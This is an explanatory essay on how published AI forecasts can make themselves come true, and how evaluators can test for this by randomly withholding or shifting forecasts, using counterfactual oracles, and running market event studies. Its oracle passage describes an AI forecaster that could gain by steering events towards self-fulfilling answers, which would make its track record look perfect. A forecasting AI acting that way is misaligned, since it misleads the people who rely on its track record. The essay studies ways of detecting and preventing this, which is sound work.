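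This still doesn't show that the June projection worked as a commitment. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's new chair, had just dropped forward guidance from the committee's statement, and in October he still declined to preview decisions, as ActionForex reported in *Fed's Warsh Declines October Rate Signal* (2026). He said members did not feel bound by their projections. If they would have raised rates anyway, the projection was accurate because they knew their own intentions. If publishing it made them readier to act, it worked partly as a commitment. Warsh has complained that Fed officials "hold onto those forecasts longer than they should", a tendency researchers call forecast adherence.

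An AI that forecasts rain cannot make it rain, so its forecast cannot be a commitment. But a carmaker that adopts an AI's delivery forecast as its sales target can work to meet that target, even if the AI's developer never intended the forecast as a commitment. An evaluator therefore has to ask who controls the outcome as well as who made the forecast.

### Coordination without information

A public forecast can also influence people because each of them knows that the others have seen it. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model a large group of people who want their choices to be close to the truth but also close to everyone else's. Investors are in this position if they care both what a share is worth and what others will pay for it. Each person sees a public signal y and a private signal z. The precision of a signal, which is 1 divided by the variance of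 its error, is α for the public signal and β for the private one. If r, between 0 and 1, is the weight that people put on matching others, each person chooses

[αy + β(1 − r)z] / [α + β(1 − r)]

When r is 0, each signal counts in proportion to its precision. As r rises, people rely more on the public signal, because it is a better guide to what others will do. If the signals are equally precise, the public one gets half the weight when r is 0, two-thirds when r is 0.5 and five-sixths when r is 0.8.

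Suppose a share is really worth $100, but an AI publishes a forecast of $106. We can treat people's average choice as the price. In a large group the errors in private signals cancel out, so the price is $103 when r is 0, $104 when it is 0.5 and $105 when it is 0.8. The forecast overstates the share's worth by $6 in every case, but it misses the price by $3, $2 and $1 respectively, so it looks more accurate the more people care about matching one another.

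Morris and Shin also show that a more precise public signal can leave people worse off, because they overreact to its remaining error. But their formula implies that this can happen only if private signals are more than eight times as precise as the public one. The economist Lars Svensson replied in a paper also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, describing their model in the subtitle as "Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con".

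In this model, people ignore a public signal if they know that it contains no information. But when more than one outcome would sustain itself, such a signal can still coordinate them. Economists call it a sunspot. For example, if depositors always withdraw their money from a bank that a famous AI names, each of them is right to withdraw because the others will, even if the AI picked the bank at random.

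Coordination also makes market prices a poor check on a forecast. Warsh argued in June that when markets are only "reflecting back what we've said", the Fed loses its most important source of information. Similarly, if traders follow an AI's forecasts, market prices cannot independently confirm those forecasts.

AI agents may make the same choice even when they aren't trying to match one another. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) points out that agents built from the same model may interpret a shared message in the same way. This can make a forecast false as well as true. For example, if everyone avoids a road because it is forecast to be crowded, the road stays empty.

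### Five explanations for an accurate forecast

Suppose that an AI forecasts a bank's failure and the bank then fails. An evaluator has five explanations to consider, and more than one may be true:

- Shared news: the AI and the public had read the same reports of the bank's losses, and it would have failed anyway.
- Insight without influence: the AI found losses that the public had missed, but nobody's response to the forecast changed the outcome.
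- Influence through information: the AI found real losses, and depositors who learned of them from the forecast withdrew their money and brought the bank down.
- Influence through coordination: the forecast told depositors nothing new about the bank, but they withdrew their money because they expected others who had seen it to do the same.
- Commitment: somebody with power over the bank, such as a lender that had endorsed the forecast, cut off its credit to make the forecast come true.

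## Withhold or randomise forecasts and compare the outcomes

If a bank fails after an AI forecasts its failure, the track record alone fits all five explanations. An evaluator can narrow them down by randomly choosing which forecasts to publish and which to withhold, then comparing how the two groups of events turn out. If the AI had only read the same news as everyone else, or had an insight that nobody acted on, the bank would have failed even if the forecast had stayed secret. If the forecast worked through information, coordination or commitment, withholding it would have made the bank less likely to fail. The evaluator has to compare groups because nobody can see both outcomes for one bank.

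### How to run the test

1. Choose the questions and write the rules for resolving them before anyone makes a forecast.
2. Have the forecaster answer every question, then fix and timestamp the answers. One way is to publish a cryptographic hash of each forecast, a code that would no longer match if anyone changed the forecast. The evaluator should add a secret random string before computing the hash. Otherwise an outsider could hash every probability from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matches.
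3. Draw at random which forecasts to publish, using a computer that the forecaster and its owner don't control.
4. Publish those forecasts and keep the rest from everyone who could act on them, including the owner's traders.
5. Have someone who doesn't know the draw resolve the questions, then score both groups.

The forecaster must not have access to the result of the draw when it makes its forecasts. Otherwise it might take more care over the forecasts that would be published, and the two groups of forecasts would differ for reasons other than publication.

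A forecaster may change its forecast if it knows that publication will be decided at random. In the bank example, the chance of failure is 0.2 if the forecaster publishes nothing and 0.2 + 0.5P if it publishes a forecast of P, so a forecaster that is sure of publication should forecast 0.4. If publication has only an even chance, the average chance of failure is 0.2 + 0.25P, so the matching forecast is about 0.27. The evaluator can avoid this problem by asking for two forecasts, one that assumes publication and one that assumes none. The evaluator then decides at random whether to publish the first, and scores the second against the outcomes in cases where nothing was published.

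Leaks make the effect of publication look smaller. Suppose that publication improves the Brier score by 0.02, but a fifth of the withheld forecasts leak and have the same effect as published ones. The measured improvement is then only 0.016. The evaluator should leave each leaked question in its original group and record the leak, so that the final estimate can be corrected. Moving leaked questions into the published group would spoil the random assignment, because a forecast that a famous bank will fail is more likely to leak than one about a small town's budget.

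### Two ways to estimate the effect

The simpler estimate is the average Brier score of the withheld forecasts minus that of the published ones. This difference is the improvement in score due to publication, which can be zero even when publication has a large influence on events.

A regression gives more detail. Let Y be the outcome, f the forecast and T a variable that is 1 if the evaluator published the forecast and 0 if not. The regression is

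Y = a + bf + cT + d(f × T) + error

The slope b measures how strongly outcomes follow the forecasts when the forecasts are withheld. The slope is b + d when they are published, so the interaction d measures how much publication changes the link between forecast and outcome. Publishing a forecast f changes the probability of the event by c + df.

The table compares three forecasters. A has no influence on events, B is a pure steerer, and C is in between. C also forecasts 0.9 or 0.1 and is calibrated when its forecasts are published, but without publication those events would have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

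| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope when withheld (b) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slope when published (b + d) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction (d) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Improvement in Brier score | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

For B, c is −0.5 and d is 1, so publishing a forecast of 0.9 raises the event's probability by 0.4, and publishing a forecast of 0.1 lowers it by 0.4. If publication weakens the link between forecast and outcome, d is negative. This can happen when a school gives extra help to the pupils most likely to drop out. If publication makes every event more likely by the same amount, d is zero and the influence appears only in c, so an evaluator should report both c and d.

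### How many questions the test needs

The number of questions needed in each group is about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the smallest difference in Brier scores the evaluator wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the score across questions. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance (the test's power) of detecting a real difference of size Δ. If Δ is 0.02 and σ is 0.20, n is about 1,570, or 3,140 questions in all. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions.

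A difference of 0.02 can represent a small or a large influence. If every forecast is 0.9, publication raised the probability of the events by 2.5 percentage points, and if every forecast is 0.6, it raised it by 10 points. Extreme steering is much easier to detect. Forecaster B's improvement of 0.32 would show up with fewer than 20 questions per group, even though B's scores vary more than the formula's example assumes. But splitting the 99 questions on which Metaculus compared bots with professionals into two groups would reliably reveal only a difference of about 0.11 or more.

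These figures assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same election are not independent, and publishing the forecast for one may affect the other nine. The evaluator should therefore publish or withhold all the forecasts about an election together. If questions come in blocks of five and the scores within a block have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of questions rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 2,800 per group.

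Effects can also spread between blocks. A published forecast that one bank will fail may frighten the depositors of another bank whose forecast is secret. The second bank's outcome then no longer shows what would have happened without the forecaster, so the comparison understates the forecaster's total influence.

Randomising forecasts across many questions cannot, on its own, show whether a forecast affected a one-off event. An evaluator could randomise forecasts for hundreds of local elections and estimate their average effect on the results, but would still have to argue that forecasts affect a presidential election in the same way.

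### Sealed forecasts and the people who know about them

In the simplest version of the test, the withheld forecasts stay sealed until the events are over. Ahrens, Lustenhouwer and Tettamanzi (2022) did this with small artificial economies in *The Stabilizing Effects of Publishing Strategic Central Bank Projections*. They put 168 people into 24 groups of seven. In each group, six people repeatedly forecast inflation, and a computer model used their median forecast to calculate inflation. The seventh, who had forecast best in the practice rounds, worked for the central bank. Late in the experiment, a series of shocks pushed every economy into recession.

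In six of the economies, the central bank kept its forecasts secret. In another six, a human central banker published projections and was paid both for keeping inflation near its target and for being believed. In a third set, a computer published projections that it biased to steer the economy, usually towards the target. Before the recession, both kinds of published projection reduced the average squared gap between inflation and its target by about two-thirds. During the recession, three of the six economies with secret forecasts fell into a deflationary spiral, in which falling prices and falling output feed on each other. One of the six with a human central banker also did, but none of those with the computer's projections did.

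In the economy that collapsed despite a human central banker's projections, the bank's model had predicted a spiral, and this central banker, unlike the other five, published that prediction. The projection may not have caused the collapse, since half of the economies with sealed forecasts also collapsed. But Ahrens and colleagues also simulated economies in which everyone fully believed the central bank. In these simulations, publishing the model's forecast led to a spiral in every recession, while publishing the computer's optimistic projections never did. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) uses a different model, in which people decide whether to trust a forecast of what their group will do. It shows that searching for stable, accurate predictions can leave people as badly off as possible.

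The experiment also shows why the number of participants can be misleading. People in the same economy affect one another, so each version of the experiment gave only six independent results. Ahrens and colleagues found that the difference in the number of spirals between the sealed economies and all the others fell just short of significance at the 5 per cent level.

The box experiments described earlier suggest that sealing a forecast may not be enough if people know it exists. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, measured the effect in studies of 1,305 people. Their main task was based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. The first box held a guaranteed dollar. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

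In the first study, 41 per cent of participants took only the second box when they believed that an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger study, the figures were 42 to 45 per cent and 15 per cent respectively. The system in the experiments did not actually predict anything, so the effect did not depend on its skill. In imagined situations such as a job interview, predictions by human experts also had an effect, which was somewhat larger than that of predictions by an AI.

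Naito and Shirado then had some participants play five rounds in which the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. Its apparent accuracy rose from 48.5 to 69.3 per cent, although it learned nothing. Participants learning from experience to take both boxes could explain much of the rise, because the second box was always empty and anyone who took it alone earned nothing that round. Either way, an evaluator who saw only the AI's results would have thought it was improving.

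A choice between two boxes is very different from a bank run, and people may care less about a forecast of somebody else's behaviour than about one of their own. An evaluator can still check for the problem by adding a third group of questions, for which nobody outside the test knows that a forecast exists. If events turn out differently when people know there is a sealed forecast, that knowledge has an effect.

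### Rewarding only the forecasts that nobody reads

Random withholding can also remove a forecaster's incentive to steer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that answers questions and is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Each time it answers, there is a small chance of an "erasure", when an automated system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. People read the answer only if there is no erasure, and the oracle then gets no reward.

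Let E be the event of an erasure, and let I be 1 if it happens and 0 if not. If o is the oracle's answer, F the quantity it is predicting and S a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

The oracle is rewarded only if its answer is erased before anyone reads it (event E), so a rewarded answer cannot affect F, the quantity being forecast. The oracle therefore does best by giving the expected value of F given E, which is what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing from a self-fulfilling answer, since its reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

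Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's prediction became public, a company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. Training reduced the network's error to zero on erased predictions but not on public ones. A forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would instead have predicted 10.5, which would have come true because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Its record would have been perfect, but nobody could have learned from it that the company would have made 6 on its own.

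For a warning, the counterfactual answer is usually the useful one, since people want to know what will happen if they do nothing in response. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that predictions of future risks should ideally be self-defeating. It describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning. This avoids hiding real answers from people, but leaves the evaluator with no real withheld forecasts to score.

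The quality of the oracle's answers depends on how well the erased ones are scored. Someone who asks whether a treatment will work must still try the treatment when the answer is erased, or there is no outcome to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting an erased question to a second oracle. If the first oracle predicts that people will read the second one's answer, it will forecast what happens after they read it rather than what would happen without any forecast.

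If three rival companies publish nearly the same probability, withholding one company's forecast shows only the effect it adds to that of the other two. To measure their joint influence, the companies would have to withhold forecasts on the same questions. If each company tossed its own coin to decide whether to publish on each question, all three would withhold on about an eighth of the questions, and the evaluator could compare outcomes for questions with zero, one, two and three published forecasts.

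### Delayed release and different numbers for different users

An evaluator who cannot keep a forecast secret for long can randomise when to release it. Suppose an AI forecasts on 1 March which of several hundred companies will default by the end of the year. The evaluator releases a randomly chosen half of the forecasts at once and the rest on 1 June, then compares the two groups' defaults in March, April and May. Everybody gets the forecasts eventually, which makes the test easier to defend, but the test misses any influence that takes more than three months to appear.

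An evaluator can also show different users different probabilities at the same time. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used this approach to measure how far a search engine can steer web traffic, an example of performative power. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results to imitate changes to the search algorithm. When they swapped Google's first result with the second or third, the share of clicks that each position received changed significantly. Because the extension ran in users' browsers, the experiment did not require Google to change its rankings. An outside evaluator might be able to vary the probabilities that consenting users see on a forecasting site in the same way.

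Hardt and colleagues used an older study of search advertisements to illustrate the scale of the effect. Showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second raised its clicks by 0.0048 per appearance, or 21 per cent of the second slot's usual rate. That study was observational, so its estimate needs stronger assumptions than an estimate from random swaps.

Withholding or randomising forecasts user by user suits outcomes that are separate for each user, such as a click, a purchase or a decision to evacuate, but it works badly when everybody shares one outcome. If half of a bank's depositors see a high chance of failure and withdraw their money, the bank fails for the other half too. Evaluators can instead randomise whole groups that have little contact with one another. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a music experiment by Matthew Salganik and colleagues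 that assigned listeners to one of eight separate "worlds". An evaluator could similarly vary a forecast from town to town, if each town has its own outcome.

### Deliberately shifted numbers

Shifting the published number at random is an especially good way to separate influence from insight. A random shift contains no information about the world, so if outcomes follow it, the forecast must have influenced them. In the bank example, publishing a probability 0.05 higher for some banks and 0.05 lower for others would make the chance of failure differ by 0.05 between the two groups. Dividing that by the 0.10 difference between the forecasts gives 0.5, which means the public's reaction raises the chance of failure by half the increase in the published probability. With about 40 per cent of the banks failing, measuring this would take roughly 1,500 banks per group.

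Salganik and Duncan Watts tried a much larger distortion in *Leading the Herd Astray*. In an online market where 12,207 people listened to and downloaded songs by unknown bands, they inverted the popularity figures, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The inverted ranking as a whole did not, partly because the very best songs, whose quality gave them some protection against the false figures, eventually recovered.

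Raising a forecast may have a different effect from lowering it. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* also describes an experiment in which Lev Muchnik and colleagues gave more than 100,000 online comments a fake upvote, a fake downvote or neither. Fake upvotes attracted more upvotes, while fake downvotes attracted more votes of both kinds and had a net effect indistinguishable from zero. An evaluator who tested only downvotes might have concluded that people ignore fake votes.

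In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran the experiment closest to a test of published forecasts. They chose 817 questions on the prediction market Manifold, where a question's price serves as the crowd's probability estimate. For each question, they randomly chose whether to place a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, place one that lowered it by 5 points, or place no bet. The bets contained no information, so a well-functioning market should have reversed their effect on the price.

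The market only partly reversed the price changes. The gap between the raised and lowered prices started at 10 points and shrank to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. By contrast, when Colin Camerer placed random bets on racehorses in the 1990s and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, their effect vanished within about 20 minutes. Racing bettors may agree more about what the odds should be, whereas traders on an obscure question may take its price as a guide.

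Differences between markets support this explanation. When a question was also on Metaculus, which gave traders another estimate, prices reversed 47 per cent of the shift in a week, compared with 23 per cent for other questions. That difference is only weakly significant, but markets with more traders also recovered faster. A second forecast therefore helps to correct a mistaken one, but if both give the same number, the second hides the influence of the first.

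At the time, traders could only spend Manifold's currency on the site or give it to charity. Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the test on 110 markets whose currency traders could exchange for dollars. A gap of 8 points shrank to 4.6 in six days, so the bets still affected prices when real money was at stake. The bets cost less than $16 each on average. The researchers had avoided closely related questions, and dropping those that might still be related barely changed the main experiment's results. Their theoretical argument that effects between questions cancel out requires as many upward shifts as downward ones, so it would not apply to a test in which every published forecast is a warning.

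All of these results are about prices. Only 46 of the 817 markets had resolved after 60 days. Among these, the estimated difference between the two groups was 8.6 points with a standard error of 18.3, which is far too imprecise to show whether the bets had changed any events. Effects on prices are much easier to detect because prices vary less than outcomes. Rasooly and Rozzi calculated that 849 markets would give them a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference in price after a week. An evaluator would need about 5,800 questions in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 3-point change in how often 50-50 events happen.

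Shifts to the forecasts must also be small enough for people to believe. In some of the laboratory economies, Ahrens and colleagues published random projections. Among participants whose own forecasts responded to the projections at all, the typical participant gave random ones a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for a human central banker's. An evaluator who tested a trusted AI with implausible numbers would underestimate its influence, and might destroy the trust that its influence depends on.

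Shifted forecasts are false. An evaluator can largely avoid this problem by running the AI twice on each question and publishing one of the two answers at random. If the runs give 0.60 and 0.66, both are forecasts the AI actually made. The gap between the two answers will usually be small, so this version needs even more questions.

### Withholding a warning

For some forecasts, the main harm of the experiment is to people who never receive a useful warning. Nobody should decide at random whether to warn a town that a dam is likely to burst. An evaluator can leave such questions out of the test, but then the results won't cover the forecasts that people have most reason to act on. Ahrens and colleagues ran their study in a laboratory partly because no central bank would risk its reputation on untested forms of "strategic deception".

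When the stakes are lower, the evaluator can withhold a smaller share of the forecasts. Under the assumptions that gave 1,570 questions per group, if it withholds one forecast in ten, it holds back only about 870 of them but needs about 8,700 questions in total. It must withhold at least 785 forecasts to detect a difference of 0.02 with the same power, however many it publishes.

Publishing a forecast may also be more dangerous than withholding it, for example when the forecast could start a bank run. An evaluator might then send every warning to the bank's regulator in confidence and randomise only whether the public sees it. That would measure how the public's reaction changes the outcome, but not how the regulator's response changes it.

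## Measure market reactions in the minutes after a forecast is released

Randomly withholding forecasts requires control over who sees them, which an outside evaluator rarely has. But if the forecaster publishes at a known time and people trade on the subject, the evaluator can measure how prices change in the minutes around publication. Economists call this an event study. They treat the difference between the price shortly before the release and the price shortly after it as the reaction to the announcement. An event study can show that a forecast changed traders' beliefs, and sometimes what they learned from it, but it cannot show on its own that the forecast changed the event.

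### Only the surprise counts

If traders expect an announcement, prices adjust before it comes. In *Monetary Policy Surprises and Interest Rates*, Kuttner (2000) studied 42 changes in the Fed's target rate between 1989 and 2000, splitting each change into the part traders had expected and the part they had not. An unexpected rise of one percentage point raised the ten-year bond yield by about 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and the one-year yield by 73, while an expected rise had no statistically significant effect on either. Without this split, a one-point rise in the target was associated with a rise of only 4 basis points in the ten-year yield.

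Kuttner worked out what traders expected from futures contracts that pay according to the average federal funds rate over a calendar month. If the Fed changes its rate on day d of a month with m days, the change affects only the remaining m − d days, so the contract moves by less than the full surprise. The correction is

surprise = m/(m − d) × change in the futures rate

For example, if a completely unexpected cut of 0.25 points comes on the tenth day of a 30-day month, the futures rate falls by 0.25 × 20/30 = 0.17 points. Multiplying this fall by 30/20 recovers the 0.25.

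A surprise can have the opposite sign to the action. In June 2003 the Fed cut its rate from 1.25 to 1 per cent, but many traders had expected a cut twice as large. Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2004), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, therefore count the cut as a tightening of 13 basis points. In January 2004 the Fed left its rate unchanged, as everyone expected, so a measure based only on the current rate would have recorded no surprise. But the Fed also dropped the phrase "considerable period" from its statement, and five-year yields rose by 25 basis points within half an hour, the largest such move in 14 years of data.

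The surprise in a published forecast is the gap between the forecast and what people expected the forecaster to say, which may differ from their own beliefs about the event. The Fed is a close parallel. It publishes its officials' economic projections at roughly every other meeting, and Bloomberg asks market participants beforehand what they expect the median projections to be. *When the Fed Reveals Its Hand* (Martinez and Sinclair, 2025) found that interest-rate surprises are typically two to three times larger at meetings with projections. The gap between published and expected projections explained about 30 per cent of the variation in surprises at those meetings, and essentially all of the difference between meetings with and without projections. Before each release, an evaluator could ask an AI forecaster's users what they expect the forecast to be.

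The Fed releases its projections at the same moment as its rate decision, which makes their effects harder to separate. Until 2015 the Bank of England published its inflation forecasts four days after its decisions, and Martinez and Sinclair note that this allowed a researcher to measure the reactions to the two separately. Similarly, a company that owns an AI forecaster could avoid making other announcements on the day it publishes a forecast.

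### How long the window should be

If the window is too long, it includes reactions to other news. On 4 September 1992 a weak jobs report came out at 8.30 in the morning, and traders immediately bet on a rate cut. The Fed did cut, and the market learned of it at 11.30. The surprise was −22 basis points over the whole day, but Gürkaynak and colleagues found that it was zero in the minutes around the cut. Using the daily figure would attribute the effect of the jobs report to the Fed.

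If the window is too short, traders may not have digested the announcement. The usual compromise is a window from 10 minutes before the release to 20 minutes after it. In June 2003, futures prices settled within about five minutes, and for most announcements an hour-long window gives much the same result as a half-hour one.

The San Francisco Fed's *U.S. Monetary Policy Event-Study Database*, an example of current practice, records changes in interest rates, share indices and exchange rates around each Fed statement, press conference and release of minutes. The window is the usual 30 minutes for statements and releases of minutes, and 70 minutes for press conferences, from 10 minutes before the start to 60 minutes after it. The database uses the median price in a ten-minute band at each end of the window, so that one misquoted price cannot distort the result (Acosta, Ajello and colleagues,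 2025, *Financial Market Effects of FOMC Communication*).

Press conferences now move markets more than the statements they follow. Since the Fed began raising rates in March 2022, surprises have had a standard deviation of 4.4 basis points around press conferences and 3.2 around statements. A surprise large enough to raise the one-year yield by 10 basis points lowered share prices by 1.9 per cent during a press conference and 0.8 per cent around a statement, though the two share-price figures cover different periods because press conferences began only in 2011. Since 2022 the press conference has often pushed rates in the opposite direction to the statement, so a window that closed before the chair spoke could give the wrong sign for the day's overall surprise. Acosta and colleagues therefore recommend measuring surprises over a window that includes both.

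Karagedikli and Kuttner (2025), in *Policy, News and Noise*, report that in recent years the rate decision has rarely surprised markets except during drastic cuts, whereas speeches by the chair strongly influence expectations. AI forecasters also publish more than a number. If one releases a probability followed by several pages of reasoning, traders may react to the probability first and change their minds as they read. The evaluator should measure both reactions and fix the length of the time window for each before looking at any prices.

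### Which prices move together

A single price shows how strongly traders reacted but not why. Jarociński and Karadi therefore tracked both a three-month interest-rate future and the S&P 500 share index before and after 240 Fed announcements from 1990 to 2016. A pure tightening of policy should raise interest rates and lower share prices, because it weakens the economy and makes future dividends worth less today. Yet in about a third of cases, rates and shares moved in the same direction. On 20 March 2001, for example, the Fed cut its rate by more than traders expected, which should have lifted shares, but they fell. The Fed's statement had warned of "substantial risks that demand and production could remain soft".

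Such cases could be noise, since share prices are volatile. Jarociński and Karadi checked by following the economy for months afterwards. After a typical surprise rise in rates that came with falling shares, output fell by about 0.1 per cent and the price level by about 0.05 per cent. When shares rose with rates, output and prices went up instead. If the movement of shares in that half-hour had been noise, output and prices would have changed in similar ways after both groups of announcements. We would expect this pattern if some announcements revealed good news about the economy, though it could also arise if the Fed and the public were both responding to earlier news.

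Andrade and Ferroni, in *Delphic and Odyssean Monetary Policy Shocks*, applied the same idea to the European Central Bank, using expected inflation in place of share prices. For an announcement that raises expected interest rates, the predicted signs are:

| What traders learned | Share prices | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy will be tighter | Fall | Falls |
| The economy is stronger | Rise | Rises |

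The choice of the second price can change the conclusion. News of an oil shortage, for example, could raise interest rates and lower share prices, so it would look like tighter policy in the first column. But it would raise expected inflation, which tighter policy would lower.

Andrade and Ferroni also show that a weak average reaction can hide opposing effects. News about the future path of interest rates seemed to have no significant effect on European share prices. When they separated the two kinds of news, they found that shares fell when lower expected rates signalled a weak economy and rose when lower expected rates signalled easier policy, so the effects had roughly cancelled out. News about the economy dominated before 2012 and news about policy afterwards, when the European Central Bank began to give explicit guidance. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that traders will always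 read an AI's forecasts in the same way.

Signs alone rarely give an exact split. Suppose interest rates rise by 6 basis points and shares don't move. If policy news and news about the economy affect shares equally strongly, each accounts for 3 points of the rise. If policy news affects shares twice as strongly, it accounts for 2 points and news about the economy for 4. Jarociński and Karadi therefore report a range of possible answers. They also tried a cruder version that assigns each month's surprise wholly to one cause. Its measure of policy news had a correlation of 0.88 with the full method's, but its measure of news about the economy had a correlation of only 0.54.

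### Comparing release days with ordinary days

Even a short window can contain influences in both directions, because interest rates affect share prices and share prices affect what traders expect the Fed to do. Rigobon and Sack (2002), in *The Impact of Monetary Policy on Asset Prices*, get round this by comparing days when the Fed makes news with the days just before. Let i be the change in the interest rate and s the change in share prices:

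i = βs + γz + e

s = αi + z + u

Here z is other news that affects both, e is news about policy, u is anything else that affects shares, and α is the effect of interest rates on shares that the economist wants to know. On days when the Fed speaks, the variance of e goes up. If nothing else changes, the variance of i rises by some amount k and its covariance with s rises by αk. Therefore

α = change in covariance / change in variance of i

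The name for this is identification through heteroskedasticity, which simply means unequal variance. In this made-up example, i is in basis points and s is in tenths of a per cent:

| | Ordinary days | Fed days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of i | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Covariance of i and s | 2 | −6 | −8 |
| Variance of s | 10 | 18 | 8 |

The estimate of α is −8/8 = −1, so each basis point lowers shares by 0.1 per cent. An ordinary event study using only the Fed days would have given −6/12 = −0.5, half the true effect. The last row provides a check, since the change in the variance of s divided by the change in covariance should also equal α, and 8/−8 is −1. In daily data, Rigobon and Sack found that event studies understated the effect on share prices and overstated the effect on government bond yields.

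Rigobon (2003), in *Identification Through Heteroskedasticity*, showed that two such regimes are just enough to identify the system. But the method fails if everything becomes more volatile by the same proportion. If all the figures for ordinary days had doubled on Fed days, the estimate would be 2/4 = 0.5, which has the wrong sign. Lewis (2018), in *Robust Inference in Models Identified via Heteroskedasticity*, shows that the usual margins of error become unreliable when variances barely change or change nearly in proportion. Akbal and Dovi (2026), in *Robust Inference Via Heteroskedasticity in Linear Models*, offer a test that remains valid in such cases and does not require labeling the two kinds of day in advance.

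This method could suit an AI forecaster that reads share prices all day while traders read its forecasts. Installing a new model can make the forecasts jump for reasons unrelated to the companies, so the evaluator might compare the days when this happens with the days just before. Days when companies report profits would not work, because that news moves both share prices and forecasts.

### An AI forecast that a firm will default

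The design below applies these methods from central banks to an AI forecaster. The predicted reactions are based on economic reasoning, not on a study of AI forecasts.

Suppose an AI forecasts a 30 per cent chance that a manufacturer will default on its debts within a year, when traders expected a forecast of 10 per cent. One price to watch is the yearly premium on a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the firm defaults. The premium is roughly the chance of default multiplied by the share of the debt that lenders would lose. If they would lose 60 per cent, a premium of 6 per cent implies a 10 per cent chance of default. If the premium rises to 9 per cent after the forecast, the implied chance is 15 per cent, and traders have moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's number. These figures are approximate because the premium also includes a reward for bearing risk, and traders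 may have changed their estimate of lenders' losses.

The premium would rise whether the forecast revealed that the business was weak or merely frightened the firm's lenders into refusing new loans. The firm's shares would fall in both cases too. The evaluator needs prices that should react differently:

| Price | Forecast reveals weak business | Forecast frightens lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of insuring the firm's debt | Rises | Rises |
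| The firm's shares | Fall | Fall |
| A prediction market on its sales this quarter | Falls | Little change at first |
| Shares of suppliers that depend on its orders this quarter | Fall | Little change at first |
| Cost of insuring firms in other industries that must soon renew loans from the same lenders | Little change | Rises |

The sales market gives the clearest signal, because a firm with sound products can keep selling them for a while after its bank turns hostile. The signal weakens with time, since customers may eventually avoid a manufacturer that might not survive to honour its guarantees. Rivals' share prices are a poor test because they could move either way even if the AI had found a real problem. They would fall if it had found weak demand across the industry, and rise if it had found that customers were leaving this firm for its competitors.

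Some forecasts will both reveal a real weakness and frighten lenders by revealing it. In that case the evaluator can report only a range for each effect, as Jarociński and Karadi do. Recording the same prices at the same time on days when the AI publishes nothing also helps. If the sales market often moves as much on those days, its fall after the forecast is little evidence that the forecast caused it.

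Market reactions are hardest to measure in the price of the debt itself. Acosta and colleagues allow two days for corporate bond spreads to react to the Fed, because corporate bonds trade less actively than shares. Even then, they estimated that press conferences had close to zero effect on the spreads of medium-grade companies, with a very wide margin of error. The effect of one AI forecast about one firm would be even harder to detect, so the evaluator would need to pool many releases.

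### When there is no clean window

Many prediction markets are too thin for a 30-minute window. If nobody trades during that time, the price won't change even if people's opinions do. The San Francisco Fed's database handles the rare cases of this kind by searching up to 24 hours for three distinct prices, but in a thin market that would often stretch the window from minutes to a day. A thin market can also exaggerate a reaction, since one excited trader may move the price a lot.

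Some AI forecasters revise their probabilities whenever news arrives, so they have no fixed release time. An evaluator could ask the owner to publish at a set minute, preferably one chosen at random so that it doesn't coincide with company announcements. If the owner refuses, the comparison of variances may still work, but an ordinary event study would mostly measure the market's reaction to the news that prompted the revision.

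If subscribers receive the forecast at nine o'clock and the public receives it at noon, the subscribers' trades may have moved the price before then. The reaction measured from noon would then be too small, perhaps zero, even if the forecast had a large effect. Measurement should therefore start when the first person who could trade on the forecast gets access to it, including the owner's traders.

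A reaction can also fade, as it partly did within a day of the Kid Rock poll and over several weeks in the Manifold experiment. A half-hour window would record both at close to full size. The evaluator should check the price again after a day, a week and a month, although other news makes each later reading less precise.

### A change in price is not a change in the event

Suppose an AI discovers that a firm has hidden its losses and forecasts that it will default. The firm's shares may collapse within minutes, even if the firm would have defaulted on the same day without the forecast. Unless the forecast outcome is itself a price, the market reaction measures only a change in beliefs. To show that the forecast influenced the outcome, the evaluator must also check whether the change in beliefs altered what people did, for example whether lenders refused to renew loans they would otherwise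 have renewed.

Price changes can't show whether a forecast anticipated trouble or caused it, even if traders understand the situation perfectly. If they know that the business is sound but expect the forecast to scare its lenders, they will raise their estimate of the chance of default, just as they would if the forecast had revealed real losses. An unchanged price also doesn't prove that a forecast had no influence. A bank may quietly cut a small firm's credit because of an AI's forecast, and there may be no market in which the reaction would be visible.

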